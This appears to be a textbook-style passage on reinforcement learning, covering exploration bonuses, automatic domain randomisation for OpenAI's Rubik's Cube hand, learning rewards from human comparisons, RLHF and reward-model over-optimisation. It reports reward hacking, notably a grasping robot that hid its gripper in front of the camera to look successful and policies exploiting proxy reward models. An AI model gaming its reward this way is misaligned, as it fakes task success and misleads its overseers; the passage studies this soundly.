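The method assumes that the learner can save a situation and return to it, which is possible in a simulator but not with a physical robot. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that robot policies usually train in simulation anyway. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door, and was rewarded only for success. A count-based bonus using the same cells found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times the experience that Go-Explore's exploration phase used. After the second phase, Go-Explore's policies succeeded in 99 percent of trials.

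The program can also learn to return to earlier states by its own actions, without restoring the simulator. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, mentions an earlier system of this kind that scored only about 1,000 on Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues later built a version of Go-Explore that returns with a learned policy and handles randomness throughout training.

### One hard game and the others

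By 2019, researchers had reported record scores on Montezuma's Revenge with several bonuses, but they had used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared the bonuses under the same conditions. They added each one to Rainbow, a strong version of Q-learning with neural networks, trained for 200 million frames and tuned the bonuses' settings on Montezuma's Revenge. The comparison included pseudo-counts, the learned-feature bonus of Pathak and colleagues, and random network distillation. The baseline was *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the program usually takes the action it rates highest and otherwise takes a random one.

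On Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy did badly and the bonuses helped. The 2016 pseudo-count scored about 5,000 points, matching the newer methods. But the ranking of methods on this game did not predict their ranking on others. On five of six games classed as hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and on Gravitar ε-greedy beat them by a wide margin. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that progress on these games may have come from better credit assignment in the underlying algorithm. On four games that are easy to explore, the learned-feature bonus and random network distillation matched ε-greedy, while pseudo-counts did worse on all but one.

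The comparison was somewhat unfair to random network distillation, because Ali Taïga and colleagues used its bonus without the separate reward streams and other techniques, and 200 million frames is a tenth of the experience behind the score of 8,152. The table above supports the same conclusion, though, since random network distillation more than tripled the score on Montezuma's Revenge and added nothing on Solaris. A bonus tuned on one game is much like the overfitted rewards that Booth and colleagues found on their food-and-water grid. Designers should therefore try a new task without a bonus first, because a bonus may do harm when random actions already find the reward.

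### When the bonus changes the goal

A novelty bonus is an added reward, so it can change which policy is best, just as a constant bonus per move can keep the robot vacuum from docking. For example, if a learner's bonus for watching a coin-tossing machine stays at 0.25 per step and γ = 0.99, watching forever gives a discounted return of 25. That is more than the learner would get by reaching a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

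Bonuses that fade with familiarity are safer, but they fade slowly. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull and step on and off disappearing bridges, which they called "dancing with skulls". These moments may have kept earning a bonus because they are difficult to survive and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

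Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested several fixes on Montezuma's Revenge, using random network distillation as the bonus. The simplest is to fade the bonus out, as Behboudian and colleagues did with advice. Forbes and colleagues reduced its weight steadily to zero by the middle of training. From then on the program trained only on the game's points, so the original best policy was best again. The program did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus neared zero and never recovered.

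Another repair converts the bonus into potential-based form, so that it cancels over an episode. One version pays the bonuses as usual and takes them all back at the last step. To cancel bonuses from the start of the game, the final penalty has to make up for all the discounting in between. After 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, that multiplies the penalty by about 23,000. Forbes and colleagues found that the program never scored a point, although they ran each variant only once. A gentler version takes each bonus back after a fixed delay. They got the best results with a delay of one step, which gives

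F_t − F_{t−1}/γ,

where F_t is the bonus at step t. This pays roughly for the increase in novelty from one step to the next. It still did worse than the unmodified bonus.

Their own proposal leaves the bonus alone unless it would reverse a judgement about the game's points. It uses the separate value estimates for points (E) and bonuses (I). For each action, it compares the action's total Q-value with the total value of the state under the current policy:

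D = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + Q_I).

If the action is worse than the policy's average on points (Q_E < V_E), the correction to its reward is min(0, D − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. Otherwise, the correction is max(0, D).

Suppose a program chooses equally often between two actions. Watching the coin machine has Q_E = 8 and Q_I = 6, and walking towards the goal has Q_E = 12 and Q_I = 0. The averages are V_E = 10 and V_I = 3, for a total of 13. Without a correction, the program prefers the machine, which totals 14 against 12 for walking. The correction lowers the machine's total to just under 13 and raises the walk's to 13, so the program prefers to walk. When two actions have equal Q_E, the more novel one keeps its advantage, so the program can keep exploring.

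Unlike a potential defined on states, this correction lets the total bonus depend on what the learner does. Forbes and colleagues proved that it preserves the best policies if the values are accurate and the learner does not settle on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve. In practice the values are estimates, and early ones are poor, so one version phases in the correction during training. Over 20 runs, this version scored higher than plain random network distillation (p = 0.038), and all the variants of the correction beat the other repairs. The evidence that the correction beats the plain bonus is modest because it comes from one of several variants on a single game, and Ali Taïga and colleagues had found that results on this game are of little use for predicting results on others.

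These repairs all treat novelty as a distraction from the real goal, but finding things out can also increase the score. A *Bayes-adaptive* analysis accounts for this by including the learner's beliefs in the state. Suppose one slot machine always pays 5, and an untried one pays either 20 every time, with probability 0.1, or nothing. With ten plays left, staying with the known machine earns 50, while trying the other one once and then choosing the better earns 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 45 = 60.5 on average. With two plays left, trying it earns 8.5 on average, compared with 10 from the known machine. Watching static has no such value, because the learner finds out nothing about where the rewards are. With beliefs included in the state, the problem is still a Markov decision process, so the potential-based theorem applies, and a potential that depends on what the learner knows leaves the best way of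 exploring unchanged. This analysis is difficult to compute for a whole video game because there are far too many possible beliefs to list.

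## Curriculum training of a robot hand on a Rubik's Cube

Unlike a novelty bonus, a curriculum changes the practice tasks and not the reward. A person chose the order of the tasks in the robot vacuum's curriculum. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI instead used an algorithm that made the tasks harder as the learner improved. The robot hand they trained this way could sometimes solve the cube.

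### The solver, the reward and the simulator

The hand has five fingers and 20 motor-driven joints, and it must hold and turn the Rubik's Cube without a table or a second hand. The cube is awkward to handle because a face jams when the face next to it is too far out of line.

Choosing which faces to turn is easy for a computer, and an existing program, Kociemba's solver, did it. Its output became a list of small goals of two kinds. A *flip* turns the whole cube so that a different face is on top, and a *rotation* turns the top face by 90 degrees. The policy received one goal at a time and learned only how to reach it with the fingers. It trained on random flips and rotations rather than the solver's sequences. In OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the researchers explain that they concentrated on perception and dexterity because these were still difficult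 for machines. The project drew both acclaim and criticism, according to the news article *Cube Controversy*. The program did not teach itself to solve the puzzle, although the headline could be read that way.

The reward has three parts, while many rewards for walking have twenty or more. The hand earns 5 points for each goal it reaches and loses 20 for dropping the cube. At every step, it also earns the reduction in distance to the goal. This last part is the change in a potential equal to the negative distance, but without the discount factor of 0.998. Turning the cube back and forth therefore earns almost nothing. Akkaya and colleagues reused the whole reward unchanged from an earlier project with a plain block.

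Most of the specification effort went into the simulator. Training needed far more experience than a physical hand could supply, so all of it took place in simulation. The simulated cube has 26 pieces and 66 ways of moving. Akkaya and colleagues also measured how the real hand's joints moved and adjusted the simulated hand to match. This raised the real hand's average on a simplified cube from 4.8 to 14.3 rotations, over ten trials for each version. OpenAI's networks had solved the cube in simulation by July 2017, but a year later the real hand could still only turn a block.

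### Widening the ranges automatically

A simulator is always slightly wrong about friction, elasticity and the strength of the motors, and a policy can come to depend on those errors. A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which gives every training episode slightly different physics in the hope that the real world will fall within the range covered. A person usually sets the ranges. The policy fails on the real robot if they are too narrow, and may never learn the task if they are too wide.

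*Automatic domain randomisation* sets the ranges during training. Every physical parameter, such as the cube's size or the strength of gravity, has a lower and an upper boundary. At the start, both boundaries equal a single calibrated value, so there is only one environment. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parameter at random and set it to one of its two boundaries. Draw all the other parameters from their current ranges.
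2. Run an episode, count the goals that the hand reaches, and add the count to a list kept for that boundary. An episode ends when the hand drops the cube, takes too long over a goal or reaches 50 goals.
3. When the list holds 240 counts, average them and empty the list. If the average is 20 or more, move the boundary outwards by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move it inwards by 0.02. Otherwise, leave it where it is.

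These tests make up half of the episodes. In the other half, every parameter comes from its current range. The policy trains on both kinds of episode.

A formula converts the algorithm's step of 0.02 into physical units. The simulated cube starts out 5.7 centimetres wide, and its width in an episode is 5.7 × e^(0.15λ) centimetres, where λ is the parameter. Moving the upper boundary once therefore makes the largest cube about 0.2 millimetres wider. By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. Reaching the maximum width of 6.6 centimetres took about 50 moves of the upper boundary and at least 12,000 test episodes at that boundary.

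Akkaya and colleagues measure the ranges by the average logarithm of their widths, which they call entropy. On the cube task, their earlier hand-set ranges had a typical width of at most 0.57 in the algorithm's units, compared with 1.6 for the best policy's ranges.

Randomization ranges can only cover effects that the simulator includes. To imitate unknown effects, Akkaya and colleagues added a small network with random weights, redrawn each episode, that disturbed the hand's actions and pushed the cube. These random networks worked better than opponents trained to make the policy fail, probably because they provided more variety.

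### Did the gradual widening matter?

Akkaya and colleagues ran their main comparisons on the earlier task of turning a block to a given orientation, which needs less computing. They trained one policy on hand-set ranges and another on automatically widened ones, each for about two weeks with the same settings. In simulations with the hand-set ranges, the first policy averaged 42.5 goals in a row out of a possible 50, and the second averaged 40.5. On the real hand, the first averaged 2.7 and the second 13.3. A designer who tested only in simulation would have slightly preferred the policy that did worse on the real hand. Another policy, trained at larger scale for longer, averaged 32.0 on the real hand.

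The better transfer could have come from the wide ranges alone, regardless of whether they were widened gradually. To test this, Akkaya and colleagues took the ranges that the algorithm had reached at four stages and trained new policies from scratch on each set, keeping the ranges fixed. The policy whose ranges grew reached a high score much sooner than all four, and wider fixed ranges led to slower learning. They suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a policy starting from scratch would never learn at all. They made this comparison only in simulation, but it isolates the effect of the curriculum.

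Each policy attempted the same sequence of moves on the Rubik's Cube ten times. To save labour, each trial began with a solved cube that the hand had to scramble, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled one. The full scramble has 43 goals (26 rotations and 17 flips). Half a scramble has 22 goals, including 15 rotations.

| Ranges and training time | How the system sensed the faces' angles | Average goals reached | Half scramble | Full scramble |
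|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months (best policy) | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, months (best policy) | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The two policies that trained for two weeks used a quarter of the usual computing power, and at that scale the curriculum was not enough to solve the cube. The long runs used 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and accumulated roughly 13,000 years of experience. That total includes several months in which the team kept changing the simulator, the algorithm and the network, so it is not an estimate of what a fresh run would need.

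Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 56 percent. In one failed trial, the best policy reached 42 goals, one short of the full scramble. OpenAI's announcement calls the 26-rotation scramble maximally difficult, but that describes the length of the sequence the hand carried out. Almost no position of the cube needs 26 quarter-turns to solve, so this one almost certainly had a shorter solution.

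Part of the benefit of wide ranges seems to come from the policy's memory. No single way of moving the fingers suits every cube in the ranges, so Akkaya and colleagues expected the network to learn to identify the cube it was holding. In 10,000 simulated trials, the time per flip fell by roughly 1.6 seconds from the first flip and settled at about 4 seconds. Wiping the memory halfway through slowed the hand again. A second network could usually predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, although nobody had trained the policy to record this. The real hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove or while someone poked it with a toy giraffe, but the team did not measure how much worse it did.

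### Training wheels

Automatic domain randomisation makes the physics more varied as training goes on. A designer can instead start with easier physics and gradually return to the original, as Randløv tried in simulation in 2000. The reward never changes, so once the physics is restored, the learner is training on the real task.

Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017), in *Shaping in Practice*, did the same with a physical robot, a single leg on a boom that had to learn to hop fast. Its reward was its average speed, or zero if it moved in a way that might damage it. The policy had two adjustable numbers, the centre and the size of the hip's swing, so Heim and colleagues could measure the reward across the whole range of settings. At the robot's full weight of 600 grams, only 20 percent of the settings earned any reward. A learner that started among the other 80 percent had no evidence about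 which way to change its settings. Removing some of the payload increased the share of settings that earned a reward to 25 percent at 505 grams and 46 percent at 415 grams.

Settings learned at one stage must also earn a reward at the next. The best settings at 415 grams were barely inside the region that earned a reward at 600 grams, so a learner that moved straight to full weight could easily have landed outside it. Training at 505 grams in between solved this. A typical session through all three weights took about ten minutes. Changing the physics gradually, as Randløv did, avoids the problem, but gradual changes are hard to build into hardware.

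A designer can also change where episodes begin, as with the vacuum that started next to its dock. *Shaping the reward landscape without shaping the reward*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats the starting state and the physics as two parts of a Markov decision process that a designer can modify without changing the reward.

### Learning from a failed attempt

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced *hindsight experience replay*, a form of relabelling, in 2017. Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck to the 50-centimetre mark on a table, and each push earns 0 if the puck stops there and −1 if it doesn't. After three pushes, the puck stops at 30 centimetres. The learner stores the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once as if the goal had been 30 centimetres.

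| Push | Puck stops at | Reward if the goal is 50 cm | Reward if the goal is 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 25 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 30 cm | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every failed attempt of three pushes gets a total reward of −3, which doesn't distinguish good pushes from bad ones. With the new goal, the third push gets a higher reward than the first two, and the learner can pass credit back to them. This practice can also help with the original goal, as with the vacuum that ended on tile 13.

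*ACDER* (2020) reports that, of the ways to choose substitute goals in the original tests, the best was to give each step four or eight goals drawn from places the robot reached later in the same episode. The learning algorithm must also be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions taken under a different policy, because the arm made those pushes while the policy had a goal other than 30 centimetres. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes the result as an implicit curriculum. At first the substitute goals are places that random movements can reach, and they move closer to the real goals as the policy improves.

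If the goal is too far away, this may never happen. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance, so the learner may see only failures at the real task. Relabelling can also produce useless successes. If the arm never touches the puck, the substitute goal is the puck's starting position, and every action earns the full reward because the puck is already there.

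### A teacher that looks for regret

Another network, the teacher, can choose the tasks. If the teacher is rewarded when the learner fails, it can build mazes with no exit. To prevent this, Dennis and colleagues (2020) added a second learner and rewarded the teacher with the difference between the two learners' scores, which estimates the first learner's regret.

Suppose a maze is worth up to 10 points. If it has no exit, both learners score 0, and if it is an empty room, both score 10. The teacher earns nothing in either case. If the second learner scores 8 and the first scores 2, the teacher earns 6. The teacher therefore looks for mazes that are possible to solve but that the first learner has not yet mastered, and nobody has to rank them by difficulty.

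The estimate depends on the second learner's skill. The teacher cannot distinguish a solvable maze that defeats both learners from an impossible one, so training can stall. The estimate can also count luck as regret. If a maze has two identical corridors with a prize at the end of one, the second learner may happen to choose correctly. Practice could not have helped the first learner choose, but the teacher still earns points for building such mazes.

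### What a curriculum needs and how it fails

A robot curriculum usually needs a simulator whose physics or starting states can be changed, although Heim and colleagues used removable weights instead. It also needs a scale of difficulty, which in automatic domain randomisation is the distance from the calibrated value. The designer still has to list the parameters and decide how each one varies. OpenAI's announcement claims that the algorithm removes the need for domain knowledge. That is true of setting the ranges, but engineers still modelled motor backlash and delayed commands because the simulator lacked them.

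The curriculum also needs a measure of progress. For the hand, this was the number of goals reached per episode, much as trainers of language models use success rates to select mathematics problems of middling difficulty. The number of goals depends on how hard the episodes are. A policy can improve for a month and still reach the same number of goals, because the randomization ranges widen as it improves. Akkaya and colleagues therefore scored all the block policies on a separate, fixed set of simulations.

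A curriculum *stalls* when the learner stops meeting the standard for moving on. If the hand averages 15 goals at a boundary, the range stays the same until the policy improves. A curriculum can also move on too early, which automatic domain randomisation can correct by narrowing the range again.

*Forgetting* happens when training on new tasks overwrites skills learned on old ones. Widening a range reduces this risk because the original cube stays inside it. A curriculum that replaces one stage with the next lacks this protection. Heim and colleagues warn that settings suited to the full-weight robot may not work at all when it is lighter, and recommend keeping copies of earlier policies in case the designer has to go back a stage.

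It is harder to tell when a solvable task is useless for training. Policies trained on wider ranges of physics, including gravity the real hand will never encounter, such as 6 metres per second squared, did better on that hand at every stage, perhaps because unfamiliar physics forced them to rely on memory. Akkaya and colleagues did not test which parameters were worth varying, so some of the 13,000 years of simulated experience may have contributed nothing.

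### Bicycles in 2026

Better learning algorithms have made some of these aids unnecessary. Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues note in *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) that, about twenty years after Randløv and Alstrøm's experiments, newer algorithms trained a single network to ride a similar simulated bicycle to its target without shaping. Weyrer and colleagues still used a curriculum for a harder task, in which the bicycle had to follow curves and full circles at speeds from 2 to 7 metres per second.

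*CycleRL* (2026), which trains a bicycle controller in simulation for use on a real machine, needed about 700 million steps. The cube project's 13,000 years come to about 5 trillion steps, about 7,000 times as many, though handling a cube is a much harder problem. The learning curves in *CycleRL* resemble the effect of a curriculum, although nobody designed one. The controller first learned to stay up with abrupt movements, then became smoother and more efficient as the penalties it incurred shrank. Seo and colleagues deliberately encouraged a similar progression in their humanoids by increasing the penalties during training.

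Some projects still set these ranges by hand. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies friction between 0.6 and 1.6 in most of its tasks, mass by 10 percent either way, and motor strength between 85 and 105 percent of normal. The mass of OpenAI's simulated cube varied from about 40 to 175 percent of its average. Narrow ranges may be enough when engineers can measure the robot well, whereas OpenAI did not try to calibrate how its simulated cube moved on the full task. The published results from these bicycle projects do not show whether a curriculum would have reduced the training experience they needed. Akkaya and colleagues' 2019 comparison of growing and fixed ranges on a simulated block is more direct evidence that the order of training matters.

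## A simulated backflip learned from human comparisons

A curriculum still needs a reward that defines success, and some behaviours are hard to put into a formula. Most people can recognise a good backflip, but few could define one in terms of joint angles and speeds. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to watch pairs of short video clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and choose the better one. A neural network learned a reward that fit their choices, and the robot trained on that reward. Hopper learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time.

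The backflip took about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. Each clip lasted about 1.5 seconds, so the person saw at most 45 minutes of it. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand:

backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed).

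This also produced a backflip, but OpenAI describes it as a lot less elegant. The comparison is informal because the researchers gave the feedback and judged the elegance themselves.

### How choices become a reward

Three processes run at the same time. The policy acts in the simulator and trains on the current learned reward. The program sends pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell", usually within 3 to 5 seconds. The reward network trains on the answers collected so far. As the robot improves, the person sees better attempts and can make finer distinctions.

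The network assigns a reward to every step, and the sum over a clip is the clip's total, S. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns two totals into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

P(first preferred) = e^(S₁) / (e^(S₁) + e^(S₂)).

If the totals are 2 and 1, this is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 73 percent. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Similarly, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

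Training adjusts the network to make the person's answers as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave the clip the person chose. If the two clips have totals of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks the first and 1.31 when the person picks the second, so a surprising answer changes the network more.

A mistaken click could therefore do a lot of damage. If the totals are 10 and 0, the formula gives the second clip a probability of 0.00005, and choosing it by mistake adds a penalty of 10. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so the probability never falls below 5 percent and the same mistake adds a penalty of 3.

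They also trained three reward networks on different random samples of the answers and asked people to compare the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, hoping these comparisons would be the most informative. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. In the simulated robotics tasks, a network trained to predict comparisons also worked much better than one trained to predict scores. Using single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons for the same result.

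### Tests with the real reward hidden

The backflip has no true reward to measure a policy against, so Christiano and colleagues also ran the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games that do have rewards. They hid those rewards from the learner and blacked out the on-screen score in the games. Contractors read a short description of each task, compared clips, and were told to choose the one in which better things happen.

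With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. When a program made the comparisons using the true reward, 1,400 of them gave slightly better results than training on that reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward. In one task, contractors were told to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and this guidance helped more than a similar hand-written bonus.

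The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program improved on most of them but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. The driving game Enduro was an exception. An untrained player rarely overtakes another car by luck, so the game's own reward gives little guidance, but people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. The program trained on their choices beat the standard algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used as a baseline.

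Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing cost about $25. Each result with human answers came from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robotics tasks, so these results are weaker evidence than those with simulated answers.

### How the learned reward failed

The method failed when the reward network's training data no longer covered what the policy was doing. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. On the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward network had apparently learned from the early clips that missing the ball is bad, but had not learned enough about winning.

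In another failure OpenAI describes, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward network had learned the person's judgements correctly, but the judgements were wrong because depth was hard to see in the picture. Adding thick lines as depth cues fixed this case.

Short clips can also leave out context. In the game Q\*bert, the program never learned to finish the first level from human answers, possibly because a clip of under two seconds is hard to judge. When the researchers trained a car in Enduro to stay level with the other cars, it mostly did so but had trouble when the background changed.

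### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Comparisons were an alternative to *inverse reinforcement learning*, an older method that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described in 1998. The method starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be best. A learner can then train on that reward, including in situations the expert never demonstrated.

The method needs someone who can perform the task, and people cannot easily steer a one-legged robot through a backflip. Another problem is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. If every action earns 0, every policy is optimal, so that reward explains any expert's behaviour. Assuming that the expert tries every equally good action rules out the zero reward, but many others remain. Someone who sees the robot vacuum drive straight to its dock cannot tell whether it earns 10 for docking, loses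 1 for every move, or loses points only for moving away.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a learner cannot determine from each kind of data, even with an unlimited amount of it.

| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal expert who takes every equally good action, in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
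| An expert who usually takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones, with a known pattern of errors | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of clips that can start anywhere and have any length | Changes to the reward for impossible steps |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole episodes | Potential-based shaping with one potential for all starting states, and changes to the reward for steps that no episode can reach |

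Potential-based shaping appears in the table because it leaves the best policy unchanged, so an observer of good behaviour cannot detect it.

Moving reward between the possible results of an action can leave behaviour unchanged in one environment but not in another. Suppose a button opens either the left or the right door, each half the time, and the true reward is 10 in both cases. A reward of 20 for the left door and 0 for the right has the same average, so it leads to the same behaviour, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two rewards. This does no harm until someone moves the robot to a building where the button always opens the right door. Pressing it is still worth 10, but the learned reward may give 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an action has different consequences in the new environment, a reward learned from this kind of data can give that action any value.

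Comparing clips avoids this problem, because a person can compare a clip of the left door opening with one of the right door opening. But comparisons give no information about steps that were impossible during training and become possible later.

Surprisingly, comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors reveal more about the reward than comparisons by a perfect judge. If a judge always prefers A to B, the learner finds out only their order. If the judge chooses A 73 percent of the time, the learner also finds out that A's reward is higher by 1. The size of the gap matters when actions have uncertain results. For example, if A is better than B and B is better than C, whether a guaranteed B is better than an even chance of A or C depends on how far apart they are. This advantage requires people to make errors in exactly the pattern the formula assumes, which they probably don't.

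Christiano and colleagues compared clips of equal length, so adding the same constant to the reward at every step would raise both totals equally, and no comparison could reveal it. Such a constant can still change behavior, as when a bonus for each move made the robot vacuum avoid its dock. The researchers had removed early endings from their tasks because an ending can give away what the task is. This also made the constant harmless, since every episode then had the same number of steps.

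Demonstrations and comparisons can complement each other. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out that if a poorly trained policy stays in a small part of the game, all the clips look alike and a person's choices between them provide little information. The paper's method therefore starts by imitating an expert, then uses a learned reward to improve on the imitation.

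### From robots to language models

OpenAI then applied the method to text. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that training a model to summarise took 60,000 human labels, and that the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source because the labellers preferred them. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on example summaries. The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models drifted to the maximum length allowed.

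In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended this to general instructions. They hired 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, to label data for GPT-3. They first trained the model to imitate human-written demonstrations. Next they trained a reward model to predict which of several responses people would prefer. Finally they used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gave GPT-3's responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In RLHF, an episode is one response, and the reward model usually gives it a single score. Some developers have since replaced the human judges with a language model.

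### Training too hard on a reward model

A policy can hack a reward model, as it can any other proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their models are small by current standards, but later experiments have followed their approach.

Measuring true quality throughout training would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its score on the gold model.

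They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling, in which the original model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

Gao and colleagues used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* to measure how far optimisation had moved the policy. For each response the new policy writes, its probability under the new policy is divided by its probability under the old one. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's responses. If every response the new policy writes is 20 times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

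With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The starting policy has a score of 0. The constant α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down later. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, and falls back to 0 at d = 5. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout.

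Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less certain because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small changes.

As the proxy reward model grew, α and β changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning α hardly changed, and almost all the benefit of a larger proxy came from a smaller β. In the invented example, halving β doubles the peak score and moves the peak to d = 5. Best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion responses to reach that point, so over-optimisation would no longer be the practical limit.

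Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data did not.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, which suggests that the reward model, not the policy, set the limit.

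The usual safeguard is to penalise KL divergence during reinforcement learning. This raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but not the gold score, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They suggest two causes for the curve's shape. The simpler one is noise. If a proxy equals true quality plus random error, and quality and error have equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average only 2 points better in true quality. Noise alone flattens the gain but never reverses it. The fall probably comes from the second cause, responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where people lose patience.

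Collecting new comparisons during training is a natural remedy, since it gives the reward model examples of what the policy now does. Under the simplifying assumption that α and β stay the same in every round, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a fixed distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score. This assumption can't hold indefinitely on any task, because it implies that four rounds that each stop at their own peak would improve the score four times as much as one.

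The gold model also stands in for people, who can be wrong, as the camera trick with the gripper showed. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and its labels, so total over-optimisation in practice is probably larger.

Newer *direct alignment* methods, which skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the human comparisons, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

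### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data. They propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows.

The argument treats a response's quality as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the others, so the learner can do no better than pick the best of 2M draws. The best of m draws averages at most σ√(2 ln m). This limit grows slowly, from 3.0 standard deviations for 100 draws to 4.3 for 10,000. A separate argument shows that a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The smaller of the two limits applies,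 and Aouad and colleagues proved that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of it.

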